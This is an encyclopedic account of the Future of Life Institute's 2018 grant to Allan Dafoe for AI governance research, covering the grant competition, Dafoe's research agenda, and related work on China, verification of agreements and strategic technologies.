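# The Future of Life Institute's 2018 grant to Allan Dafoe for AI governance research

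## How the grant was awarded and what it was for

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, recommended a grant of $276,000 for research on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Allan Dafoe, a political scientist whom FLI listed under Yale University, was the principal investigator of the project, which was titled "Governance of AI Programme". *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) announced the grant for FLI on 25 July as one of ten awards. All ten were for work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which FLI defined as AI that can outperform humans on all cognitive tasks, or can learn to.

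The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. Its stated aim is to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. In 2018 its activities ranged from nuclear weapons to a campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but most of the $3 million it spent that year went to research grants for the ten teams, according to its 2018 annual report, *Making a Difference*.

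Dafoe studied war and peace before he turned to AI. *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists his earlier topics as why war has declined, reputation and honour as causes of war, and why states provoke each other in a crisis. By 2018 he was working at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research institute that closed in April 2024. There he directed a small group called the Governance of AI Program, which was also the title of the FLI project. The group soon became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

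In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for a machine-learning audience, Dafoe described the field's central problem as devising "global norms, policies, and institutions" for the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. Whereas researchers in technical AI safety, FLI's main interest, study how to build a system that does what its designers want, governance researchers study who will build it, under what competitive pressure, and whether rivals who promise to be careful can check on each other. Few academics worked on such questions in 2018. In GovAI's annual report for that year, Dafoe based his hopes for growth on one and a half new project-manager posts.

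### The competition and its terms

The money came from Elon Musk, who had pledged $10 million to AI safety research. FLI spent part of the pledge on a first round of grants in 2015 and drew on it again for the 2018 round. That round opened on 20 December 2017 with a call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017). FLI wrote in the call that the field had grown considerably since 2015, but that many of the newcomers were working on the shorter-term problems of existing machine-learning systems. It therefore required applicants either to address AGI directly or to explain why their work was a necessary step towards safe and beneficial AGI.

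FLI selected grantees in two stages. Applicants first submitted a summary of 200 to 500 words, a rough budget and the principal investigator's CV by 25 February 2018. A panel assembled by FLI screened these and, around 23 March, invited some applicants to submit a full proposal by 20 May. A full proposal contained a research plan of five to fifteen pages, a detailed budget, and a list of all other funding that the project's senior people had or were seeking. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence. A panel of scientists then ranked them to determine the winners, and could adjust their budgets. The criterion at both stages was expected positive impact per dollar, and FLI said it would fund risky research if the possible payoff was large enough.

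FLI directed the grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation rather than paying the winners itself. Such a fund is an account at a public charity, which owns the money, while the donor or an adviser recommends where it should go. FLI's lists therefore give an "amount recommended" for each project and no amount paid. Due diligence came after the announcement, and a university outside the United States had to prove it was equivalent to a US nonprofit.

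Work could start on 1 September 2018 at the earliest and had to end by 31 August 2021. FLI allowed institutions to take at most 15% in overhead (administration and other general costs). The rest could go on salaries, teaching buyouts, workshops, publication costs and modest travel. Grantees had to send FLI narrative and financial reports, and a committee would use the annual report to decide whether a multi-year grant continued. FLI expected the committee to end some grants, cut others, and offer a few grantees more. If Dafoe's grant ran for two or three years, as FLI expected of most, he was not guaranteed the full $276,000.

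FLI also wanted to fund research that "would otherwise go unperformed due to lack of available resources". It said that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor candidate for the US National Science Foundation or a corporate research budget. It refused to fund mainstream research programmes that applicants had relabelled to fit the call. Dafoe's application did not fit these criteria perfectly, because his programme already existed and had money from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder. But research on the politics of AGI was hardly mainstream in 2018, and the reviewers should have known about the other money, since applicants had to declare it.

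### The ten awards

FLI counted 181 applicant teams, which requested a total of $47 million. Ten teams, about one in eighteen, won grants, and together they received roughly 4% of the amount requested. The table lists the amounts and affiliations that Conn published, along with each project's share of the total awarded.

| Principal investigator | Project | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe, Yale | Governance of AI Programme | $276,000 | 13.8% |
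| Marcus Hutter, Australian National University | The Control Problem for Universal AI | $276,000 | 13.8% |
| Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems | $250,000 | 12.5% |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Factored Cognition | $225,000 | 11.2% |
| The Anh Han, Teesside | Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race | $224,747 | 11.2% |
| Jose Hernandez-Orallo, Cambridge | Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks | $220,000 | 11.0% |
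| Peter Stone, Texas | Ad hoc Teamwork and Moral Feedback | $200,000 | 10.0% |
| Josh Tenenbaum, MIT | Reverse Engineering Fair Cooperation | $150,000 | 7.5% |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Value Alignment and Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning | $100,000 | 5.0% |
| James Miller, Smith College | Utility Functions | $78,289 | 3.9% |
| **Total** | | **$2,000,036** | |

Dafoe's award was the joint largest, equal to that of Hutter, who works on a mathematical theory of general intelligence. It was also the only one in political science. FLI had expected to spend very roughly 70% of the money on computer science and closely related fields, and 30% on subjects such as economics, law, ethics and policy. The projects most similar to Dafoe's were Han's, which used evolutionary game theory to model a race between AI developers, and Miller's, a guide for AGI theorists to the economic concept of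 utility. Counting those two and Dafoe's as non-technical, the non-technical share was 29%. Without Han's, which was largely computational modelling, it was 18%, most of it Dafoe's.

The sum was ordinary compared with what applicants requested, which averaged about $260,000. FLI had told them to expect awards of $50,000 to $400,000.

FLI has published no budget for the project. The total of $276,000 is exactly $240,000 plus 15%, so the budget may have been $80,000 a year for research over three years, plus 15% overhead. This breakdown is inferred only from the arithmetic, though Hutter's identical total makes it somewhat more likely that both budgets started from the same round number.

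### The proposal

The public part of Dafoe's proposal is its abstract, which FLI reproduces on the grant's page, *Governance of AI Programme* (2023). Dafoe argues there that AGI may arrive this century and could bring great benefits, including much faster scientific and economic progress, but also risks as grave as human extinction. He says that the world will need new institutions to get the benefits and avoid the worst risks, and that scholars have done very little to understand or design them. He therefore proposed to begin with questions he considered foundational.

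Dafoe asserted in the abstract that safe AGI requires new institutions, but he did not argue for this claim, even though much of the case for the project depends on it. He did not address the views that existing regulators could cope or that the problem is one for engineers. FLI allowed only 200 words, so the omission is not surprising.

Dafoe proposed four workstreams. One would examine the state of China's AI research and of its thinking on AI policy. Another would cover the changing relationship between governments and the firms that do AI research. A third would study verification, or whether the parties to an agreement on the development or use of AI could confirm that the others were keeping to it. The fourth concerned "strategically relevant properties" of AI systems, meaning features of the technology that might guide how states approach its governance. How easily a rival can copy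 a system would be one example.

Together, these questions look much like the groundwork for an arms-control negotiation. A negotiator would want to know what the other side can do and what it thinks, who controls the technology at home, whether anyone could police a deal, and which features of the technology would make a deal easier or harder. The questions fit well with Dafoe's earlier work on conflict between states.

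Dafoe promised academic publications, workshops, and consultations with leading actors in AI development and policy. FLI had encouraged applicants to state what they would produce and in which year, but the abstract gives no numbers or dates. If Dafoe provided them, they were in the unpublished part of the proposal. Consultations also leave little public trace, which makes the grant harder to assess from outside.

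### The one-in-twenty estimate

To show how serious the risk was, Dafoe cited "a recent survey" in which the median AI researcher saw at least a one-in-twenty chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He did not name the survey in the abstract, but the figure matches one in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Dafoe and Owain Evans, another of the ten grant winners, were two of the paper's five authors, who thanked FLI among their supporters.

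The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) responded in May and June 2016. One question concerned the long-run effect on humanity of "high-level machine intelligence", which the team defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents spread their probability over five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability was 20% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)".

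Dafoe reported the figure accurately, but 5% is not an estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe, because the question was about the effects of such machines once they exist. The survey gave extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, which Dafoe's phrase "as extreme as" allows for. Four in five of the researchers contacted did not answer. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and described the differences as small, but the respondents averaged about 2,700 citations against 4,500 for the others and had been in the field for fewer years. This comparison does not show whether the non-respondents were more or less worried.

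Later surveys have mostly had the same result. The newest comparable one is from October 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers from a wider set of publication venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median for an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, and the mean was 9%. The team also asked about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, in three different wordings, and got medians of 5% or 10%. A 2019 survey that they cite had a lower median of 2%. The 2023 figures did not appear in a journal until October 2025. That month, AI Impacts, the organisation behind the series, said in its *FAQ* that the results of a further round, from 2024, were "coming soon".

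*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that Dafoe's 2018 figure overstated researchers' concern.

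### Yale or Oxford

FLI's rules required it to send each award to the investigator's institution, which then paid it out. It is unclear which institution that was for Dafoe. Conn's announcement listed him at Yale, with a Yale email address, but also quoted him speaking for "the team here at the Governance of AI Program", which was in Oxford. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), the research agenda he published a month later and five days before any grant could start, gave only his Oxford affiliation. The Oxford Martin School's profile, *Allan Dafoe*, dates his Yale professorship to before 2016, but Open Philanthropy placed him at Yale in 2017, when it recommended funds for the same line of work, and later directed a gift to Oxford. He most likely held a post at Yale while doing more and more of his work at FHI.

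FLI's rules allowed both routes. Yale, as a US university, did not have to document its tax-exempt status, but passing money on to Oxford would probably have counted as a subaward, which FLI discouraged. Dafoe thanked FLI as a funder in GovAI's 2018 annual report, but this is only weak evidence for Oxford. FLI had also recommended $1.5 million for an Oxford research centre in its 2015 round, as it announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched*, so the thanks may refer to that grant.

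FLI does not name the institution that received the money on the grant's page, in the announcement or in its 2018 annual report. Its *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* page marks the whole round as "Completed" but has no final report for Dafoe's project or the other nine. FLI also required financial reports from grantees, which would presumably show who held the money and how it was spent, but it has not put those on its grant pages either. Any payment to Yale should appear in the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's tax returns, because US charities have to itemise their larger domestic grants.

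## What Dafoe's 2018 research agenda says and how it relates to the grant

A month after FLI announced the grant, Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, a 53-page survey of the questions he thought the new field should study. The dates rule out the possibility that FLI paid for the agenda, even though the grant and the agenda came in the same summer and covered the same subject.

### Dates and funding

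On the agenda's title page, Dafoe dates the first draft to July 2017 and version 1.0 to 27 August 2018. The Future of Life Institute opened its grant competition five months after the first draft and scheduled the first payments for 1 September 2018, when the agenda was already public.

Dafoe's talks show how the agenda developed. In 2017, at a Boston conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, he divided the work into only two parts, technical safety and "AI strategy". By December he was using the agenda's three-part division, which appears in his slides for an invited talk at the NIPS machine-learning conference (Dafoe 2017). The slides are titled *Governing the AI Revolution*, but the programme lists the talk as *International Security and the AI Revolution*. The abstract of his Stanford talk on 25 January 2018 shares much of its wording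 with the agenda's abstract. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published that May, he described the agenda as "in the works".

Dafoe had also raised the grant's questions before FLI asked for proposals. His NIPS slides list all four of the grant's later workstreams as sample topics, in similar words. FLI did not suggest these questions, though it may have chosen which of them to fund.

In the agenda, Dafoe thanks about forty people for comments and other help, but no funder. He mentions FLI only in references and links, such as links to its AI policy web pages. In its 2018 annual report, GovAI listed the agenda first among its publications and thanked Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and FLI for their support, but did not say which publications each had funded. Open Philanthropy most likely funded the drafting, as it was already supporting his work in 2017.

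The grant could have paid for the later revisions Dafoe promised and for research on the agenda's questions. The prospect of FLI's money might also have made it easier to spend other funds in August 2018, but this is very unlikely to have affected the agenda much, since the text was already a year old.

### Governance and safety

In the agenda, Dafoe keeps the definition of the AI governance problem from his slides and leaves the technical questions to AI safety. He suggests that the two fields together cover all the work needed for beneficial AI. The task of governance is to see that the people in charge have the incentives, time and resources to act for humanity's benefit.

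How hard that is depends partly on engineering. Dafoe's "safety production function" describes how the safety of a system depends on the money, talent, computing power and testing time that developers put in. On the most optimistic view he describes, preventing catastrophe would add 1–10% to the cost of development, on a middle view 10–100%, and on the most pessimistic view more than 100%. Existing institutions may cope if safety is cheap and a small lead over rivals is worth little. If safety is expensive and a small lead is worth a great deal, developers will be under pressure to skimp on safety, and governments may need far more drastic measures. Some people think safety would be manageable if developers had two years to work on a finished system, and almost impossible otherwise.

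Dafoe imagines that in a year's time a leading lab sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, the lab expects to develop superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research, but it does not know which will come first or how to make them safe. Dafoe asks what the lab and governments should do, and he describes AI governance as preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. States rarely negotiate a treaty and set up an agency to enforce it in under two years, so most of the preparation would have to come before the lab's discovery.

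### Four risks and why they call for institutions

Dafoe names four sources of catastrophic risk:

- **Robust totalitarianism.** Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could entrench a dictator. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, and autonomous weapons would remove that check.
- **Great-power war.** AI could give an advantage to whoever strikes first, shift the balance of power, or make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage.
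- **Misaligned systems.** Developers could build broadly superhuman AI whose goals do not fully match human values, with extinction as a possible result. Racing makes this likelier, because safety work takes time.
- **Value erosion through competition.** Even without a sudden disaster, states and firms might keep sacrificing what they care about in order to stay competitive.

He treats all four as negative externalities, the economist's term for harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. A lab that cuts its testing short to beat a rival keeps the profits if all goes well but shares the damage with everyone else if it doesn't, so it will take more risk than the world as a whole would want. A government can tax or regulate a polluting factory, but the harms from AI could cross borders and affect later generations, and no government answers to all the people at risk.

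Dafoe concludes that the right institutions are "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with these risks. This is a very strong claim. One view he lists is that companies already have good reason to build safe systems, just as they have good reason to build bridges that stand up. If so, the case for new institutions to prevent misalignment is much weaker, though the case concerning dictators and war is unaffected. Institutions also seem insufficient if nobody knows how to make a powerful system safe, unless they could stop people from building one. Dafoe considers this and says that stopping them may require central control of AI development or close surveillance of AI projects.

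### The three clusters

Dafoe compares the three parts of the field to planning a city. Someone has to know the price and strength of steel, someone has to understand what developers and residents want, and someone has to draw up a plan.

The *technical landscape* covers what AI could do, how soon, and how hard it will be to make safe. One question is whether many capabilities will arrive at once. Dafoe illustrates how this could happen with the function f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z), in which progress equals the lowest of three inputs. If computing power and data are both at 1 but algorithms are at 0, progress is 0, and it jumps to 1 when algorithms catch up. If progress is this sudden and broad, he says, much of the research on the order in which capabilities will appear would be wasted.

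*AI politics* is about how firms, governments, researchers and the public pursue their interests. It covers unemployment, trade and military competition. Dafoe asks, for example, under what circumstances a state would take control of AI research or treat it as a matter of national security. He uses the Soviet satellite Sputnik to show how fast policy can change. The Eisenhower administration knew of Soviet progress and did not want a space race, but within months of the launch the United States had reoriented its technology policy and founded the research agency now called DARPA.

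In *AI ideal governance*, Dafoe asks what people would build if they could cooperate. He asks, for instance, whether they could commit now to sharing the future wealth from AI. Such a promise may be easier to get while the wealth is distant and nobody knows who will own it. This part is four pages long, compared with nineteen for the technical landscape and fourteen for politics, and Dafoe calls it the least developed in both the agenda and the field.

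### Why a race makes verification matter

In a technology race, being ahead brings large gains. Suppose two states are close to building a powerful AI system. Each would prefer that both test carefully, but a state that is careful alone may lose the race. They could agree to slow down, but if neither can see what the other is doing, each has reason to fear that the other will cheat, and a reason to cheat first.

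Dafoe lists six conditions that make international cooperation more likely, one of which is that compliance is "easily, publicly, and rapidly verifiable". He thought AI compared badly with other fields on this condition and three others: agreement on what compliance means, low risk if the other side cheats, and weak incentives to cheat. But he also thought states might come to see unrestricted racing as a threat to their existence, and he considered relations between China and the West fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races.

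Dafoe explained part of the difficulty to 80,000 Hours. The Americans who planned international control of nuclear energy in 1946 could identify steps in the nuclear cycle that a country would take only if it wanted a bomb, and inspectors could watch for those steps. But an AI system built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one with little change.

In the agenda, Dafoe describes four kinds of international body. The weakest would only set safety standards, which he considers feasible and almost certainly worth doing, since states cannot police an agreement until they know what counts as breaking it. A stronger one, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also check compliance and authorise sanctions. A still stronger one might enforce the rules itself. The strongest would develop the dangerous technology and hold a monopoly on it, as in the failed nuclear plan of 1946.

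The grant's third workstream, on the prospects for verifying agreements, corresponds to the checking that the second kind of body would do, but leaves out enforcement and ownership. It also raises a conflict within the agenda, because surveillance that would help inspectors could also help a dictator. Dafoe suggests addressing this with cryptography that lets an inspector analyse data without seeing it unencrypted.

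The other three workstreams also have a place in the agenda, as the table shows.

| Workstream | Place in the agenda | Wording on the 2017 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI research and policy thought | Technical landscape: measuring inputs and performance | "China's AI landscape and opportunities for coordination" |
| Governments and AI firms | AI politics: state control of research | "Government - AI industry relations" |
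| Verifying agreements | AI politics: avoiding or ending a race | "AI verification and agreements" |
| Strategically relevant properties | Technical landscape: kinds and properties of AI | "Strategic properties of tech" |

The grant's workstreams do not fit the agenda's categories exactly. Work on Chinese policy thought, for example, belongs as much to politics as to measurement. None of the workstreams falls mainly under ideal governance, so the grant went to the better-developed parts of the field.

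### The focus on extreme risks

Dafoe says in the preface that he concentrates on extreme risks, though he does not necessarily think them likely or more important than other risks. His only stated reason for this focus is that he is writing for people who already prioritize extreme stakes, many of them effective altruists, and that reason will not persuade other readers to share it.

He also declined to rank the questions, and advised researchers to choose based on their skills and interests. This was reasonable in such a young field, but gave funders little guidance. He was more selective with FLI. In the announcement, Conn quotes him saying that his team had identified questions "among the most important to tackle". The four workstreams are the closest he came to a ranking that summer.

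*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a later agenda by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers similar dangers but includes misuse by rogue actors instead of value erosion. It takes a position, arguing that governments should build the capacity to halt dangerous AI development. It organizes its research questions by how the world might respond to advanced AI.

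Critics usually object that a focus on extreme risks distracts from harm that AI is already doing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The objection applies to Dafoe's agenda, which hardly mentions algorithmic bias, although the editorial was not about him. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk and the connections between them, but concedes that resources are limited.

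Before the agenda came out, Dafoe had made his own case in Boston, where he compared the problem to the study of war. Small civil wars are the most common, but the Second World War accounts for most of the battle deaths in his data, so a researcher who studied only common wars would miss most of the deaths. He then extended the argument to extinction. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there would be 10,000 trillion future lives, and even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing them would be worth a lot. He said the numbers were only an aid to thinking.

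Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours two less ambitious arguments. He said that anyone who cannot rule out a large risk should put some effort into addressing it, and that even the AI of the time could cause extreme harm without further scientific advances, for example by revealing the positions of nuclear-armed submarines.

This doesn't settle how much effort should go to extreme risks. The argument from future lives supports a great deal, but only for people who value future generations and believe research can make a catastrophe less likely. The argument for some effort is easier to accept, and because so few academics worked on these risks in 2018, it was enough to justify a grant of $276,000.

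### The later framework

Dafoe revised his framework in "AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses", the first chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (Bullock, Chen et al., 2024). He kept the four risks but broadened two of them. He grouped totalitarianism with inequality and social turbulence, and he discussed misaligned AI alongside the much older problem of keeping armies and corporations under control.

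In the chapter, Dafoe also changed the definition of "AI governance" to cover both the norms and institutions that now shape AI, good or bad, and the aim of making them better. He had already separated these two meanings in a set of slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe 2019).

Dafoe organises much of the chapter around three ways of looking at AI instead of the three clusters. He treats it as a general purpose technology like electricity, an information technology like the telegraph, and an "intelligence technology", a category in which he also puts markets and bureaucracies. The advantage is that each view has historical precedents. The telegraph, for instance, took away much of the independence of ambassadors and ship captains, and Dafoe expects autonomous weapons to let commanders bypass officers who might object to an order.

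Dafoe still treats externalities as central, but he now lists criteria for deciding whether an institution is suited to a problem. It should cover the right territory and subject, represent the people affected, and have enough expertise and influence. Traffic-safety agencies are a natural starting point for self-driving cars. For competition between great powers, he thinks the world may need global institutions that would be harder to build than any before.

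Dafoe also gives a better answer to the dispute over present and future risks. He recommends "scalable governance", meaning work on current problems that will also help with extreme ones later. This reduces the need to choose between them, at least where the same work serves both.

Some evidence suggests that people use the two texts to learn about the field. GovAI called the agenda the "most comprehensive attempt to date" to introduce researchers to it, but GovAI was Dafoe's own group. 80,000 Hours links to the agenda from its interview with him. Kristian Repo reformatted Dafoe's chapter for the autumn 2025 cohort of the FAIS Governance course.

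## What research was done on the grant's four questions

FLI has not listed the papers that Dafoe's grant paid for, so one has to look at the papers that he and his colleagues wrote on the four workstreams and judge which ones the grant probably funded.

The best evidence that the grant funded a paper would be an acknowledgement thanking FLI for funding it. Without one, it is reasonable to link a paper to the grant if it addresses a workstream and someone named on the grant began it after 1 September 2018, when work on the grant could start. If a paper came from Dafoe's group, that is only weak evidence of a link, since the group had several funders. An acknowledgement that names only another funder is evidence against a link, although authors sometimes leave a funder out.

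The Future of Life Institute names only Dafoe on its page for the grant. Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford doctoral student who studied China's AI policy, lists the grant on his CV as held jointly with Miles Brundage, Dafoe and others. Brundage, a policy researcher, was working at OpenAI by 2019 but remained affiliated with GovAI.

In its 2018 annual report, GovAI said it had "received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute". That is the exact amount FLI granted Dafoe, so the group's thanks to FLI that year were probably for this grant and not for FLI's earlier one to Oxford. GovAI thanked FLI again in 2019 and 2020. In all three years it also thanked other funders and did not say which papers FLI's money had supported.

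### Chinese AI research and policy

The best-known work on the China workstream predates the grant. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) analyses the national AI plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017. The report is dated March 2018, four months before FLI announced its awards. On the title page, Ding thanks Dafoe and Brundage for comments and names no funder.

Ding tried to correct four common beliefs: that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan, that the central government directed everything, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone there discussed safety. To test the third, he built an index of national AI potential. He estimated China's and the United States' shares of the world total for four drivers of AI development, using whatever figures he could find for both, and averaged each country's four shares.

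| Driver | What Ding measured | China (% of world) | US (% of world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile-phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; two measures of investment | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

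China's score was about half that of the United States. Some people argued at the time that China's wealth of data would outweigh its other weaknesses. Ding calculated that data would have to count more than four times as much as each other driver for the scores to be equal. The figures in the table give a multiple of about five.

The result depends more on hardware. Without that driver, the scores would be 21 and 28, a much smaller gap, and half of the hardware score came from funding for a single type of chip. The number of mobile-phone users is also a crude measure of useful data. Ding called the index a first cut, and its figures, mostly from 2015 to 2017, are too old to show the balance today.

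He found that China had little contact with Western discussions of AI safety. Of the more than 150 people at a 2017 conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California, only one worked at a Chinese institution, and FLI's first grant programme had funded no research in China. But he also found Chinese authors who took the subject seriously. A 2017 book by the research institute of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, called for "strong regulations" on AI, and lawyers who met to launch it disagreed about how much to worry.

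The evidence linking Ding's newsletter, *ChinAI*, to the grant is stronger. Each week he translated Chinese writing on AI policy and strategy, so people who don't read Chinese could follow some of the debate. He was already running it in 2018, and GovAI reported more than 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019. Ding was named on the grant, and the issues published after September 2018 match its workstream and date. The testimony on Chinese AI that he and Helen Toner, another researcher, gave to the US Congress in 2019 matches too, and would also fit the "consultations" Dafoe had promised FLI. Neither the newsletter nor the testimony has a published funding statement.

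Ding has since discussed on a Future of Life Institute podcast whether the two countries are in an arms race, and how inventing AI differs from spreading its use through an economy. The 2018 index doesn't measure use, so a country could score well on all four drivers and still be slow to adopt AI in its factories and hospitals.

### Governments and AI firms

Jade Leung, a researcher and project manager at GovAI, wrote the longest study in this workstream, her Oxford doctoral thesis *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* According to GovAI, she examined how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography changed over the life of each technology, and what lessons might apply to AI. Cryptography, for example, was largely confined to armies and intelligence agencies until the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish their own methods. By the 1990s, software firms were fighting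 the US government's export restrictions.

Leung finished the thesis in 2019. A doctorate at Oxford usually takes at least three years, so she almost certainly started it before FLI's money was available. The only clear link to the grant is that she was a member of the group.

The historical comparison also has a weakness, because technologies that began under state control may be a poor guide to one that a state tries to control later. Governments were the main early customers for much of aerospace and cryptography, whereas private companies led AI research from early in its recent growth. Ding found that companies led even in China, which he attributed to AI's very wide range of uses. The Chinese government was looking for ways to influence its large technology firms, such as setting up Communist Party committees inside them and taking special management shares.

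Cullen O'Keefe, a GovAI affiliate who worked at OpenAI, studied a narrower question in *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (2020). Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, but AI safety may require some. For example, if two leading labs agreed to delay their next systems for six months of testing, a regulator might see an illegal agreement to limit supply. National security concerns could sway antitrust decisions either way. A government might tolerate a dominant firm because it wants a national champion, or break one up because it fears depending on a single supplier. According to GovAI's 2020 report, O'Keefe looked to earlier US cases for guidance. His study is also linked to the grant only through GovAI.

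A short article from August 2019, "Export Controls in the Age of AI", fits the grant better than either of these. Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer argued from history that export controls are a poor way to preserve a lead in a technology with both civilian and military uses, and at best a niche tool. Dafoe was named on the grant, the article appeared a year after work could start, and export controls affect relations between a government and its AI firms more directly than most policies do.

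### Verifying agreements

The most detailed work on verification came from a much larger group. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that AI companies had published many ethical principles but gave outsiders few ways to check whether they followed them. It recommended making more "verifiable claims", defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. "Our system is safe" is too vague to qualify, but an auditor could investigate the claim that "an outside team spent a month trying to make our system reveal private data, and failed".

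"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommends ten mechanisms for supporting verifiable claims about AI development. Four are institutional, including independent audits and rewards for people who report flaws. Three involve software and three involve hardware.

One of the hardware proposals is that a lab should estimate in great detail how much computing power a single project used. A lab with a thousand chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in thirty days at full speed. If the lab declares only one project in that time, which used 1 × 10^24 operations, then either the chips were idle for most of the month or the lab used them for something it has not declared. An inspector would still need to know how many chips the lab had and how busy they were. But computing power is easier to check than a promise to be careful, because it leaves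 physical traces.

The report mostly covers claims that companies make to users, regulators, academics and one another. It is not mainly about agreements between states, and it discusses arms control only in an appendix. The main text comes closest to that subject in its question of how a developer could verify that its competitors "will follow best practices rather than cut corners". This is the race problem from Dafoe's agenda with companies in place of states.

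The difference matters because a government can order a company to admit an auditor, but nobody can order a powerful state to do so. A state may also be better than a company at hiding a data centre. The authors accept that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification achieves little unless governments or standards bodies have the power to act on the results.

Moderate evidence links the report to the grant. Brundage and Dafoe were both authors, the topic matches, and the project grew out of a workshop in April 2019. But OpenAI researchers led the work, and GovAI counted only three of its researchers and six of its affiliates among the 59 authors. Dafoe is listed 49th, and the names after the five lead authors appear roughly in order of contribution. Even if some of FLI's money supported the report, it can have paid for only a small part.

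Dafoe also co-wrote a 2020 paper, "Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency", which bears on the agenda's conflict between inspection and surveillance. The paper describes ways to let someone learn one fact from sensitive data without seeing the rest, and to confirm that the answer is genuine. For instance, an inspector might learn that a data centre had stayed below an agreed limit, but not what it had been computing. Matthijs Maas, a GovAI affiliate, addressed agreements between states more directly in a 2019 article on lessons from nuclear arms control for military AI. His article is linked to the grant only through GovAI, while the structured transparency paper also fits a workstream, dates from the grant period and was co-written by a person named on the grant.

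The question has since become more urgent for those who want strict international limits. For example, rivals would be unlikely to agree to the kind of halt described in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 agenda unless each could check that the others had also stopped.

### What makes a technology strategic

For the workstream on the strategic properties of AI, Dafoe and his colleagues produced two substantial pieces of theory. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, asked which goods and technologies deserve attention from the highest levels of government. Politicians often call something strategic when they only mean that it is important. Ding and Dafoe proposed a stricter test:

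Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military value. The externality is a benefit or harm that firms or individual branches of the military ignore. Nationalization is how much of that effect stays within one country and its allies instead of also reaching rivals. Because the three terms are multiplied, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns, for example, are essential to an army, but most states can easily make or buy them, so they need no special attention from national leaders.

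The authors describe three kinds of externality:

- **Cumulative.** Some industries are very hard to enter because experience and scale build on themselves, so firms invest less than the country would want. Aircraft engines are an example: Chinese producers still lagged behind the leaders despite government support.
- **Infrastructure.** Some technologies benefit many other industries, and the inventor or builder captures only part of the gain. American railways in the late nineteenth century made it easier for workers to move and for factories to sell to distant customers.
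- **Dependency.** A firm that buys from the cheapest foreign supplier does not bear the full cost to its country if the supply is cut off. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, and the British blockade stopped the shipments.

Ding and Dafoe applied the test to American fears of Japanese competition in the 1980s. In 1986 the US government treated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and elsewhere. The US depended on Japanese suppliers only for some specialised tools, and the limits held back new producers in Europe that would have reduced this dependence. Meanwhile, defence planners overlooked rayon fibre until 1988, when the only company making the type needed for missiles and rockets announced it was closing.

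The paper acknowledges that these cases illustrate the theory without testing it. The cases were also chosen and analyzed in hindsight, and the strategic parts of an industry are easier to identify thirty years later than when a minister has to decide. The formula includes no method the minister could use to measure any of its three terms.

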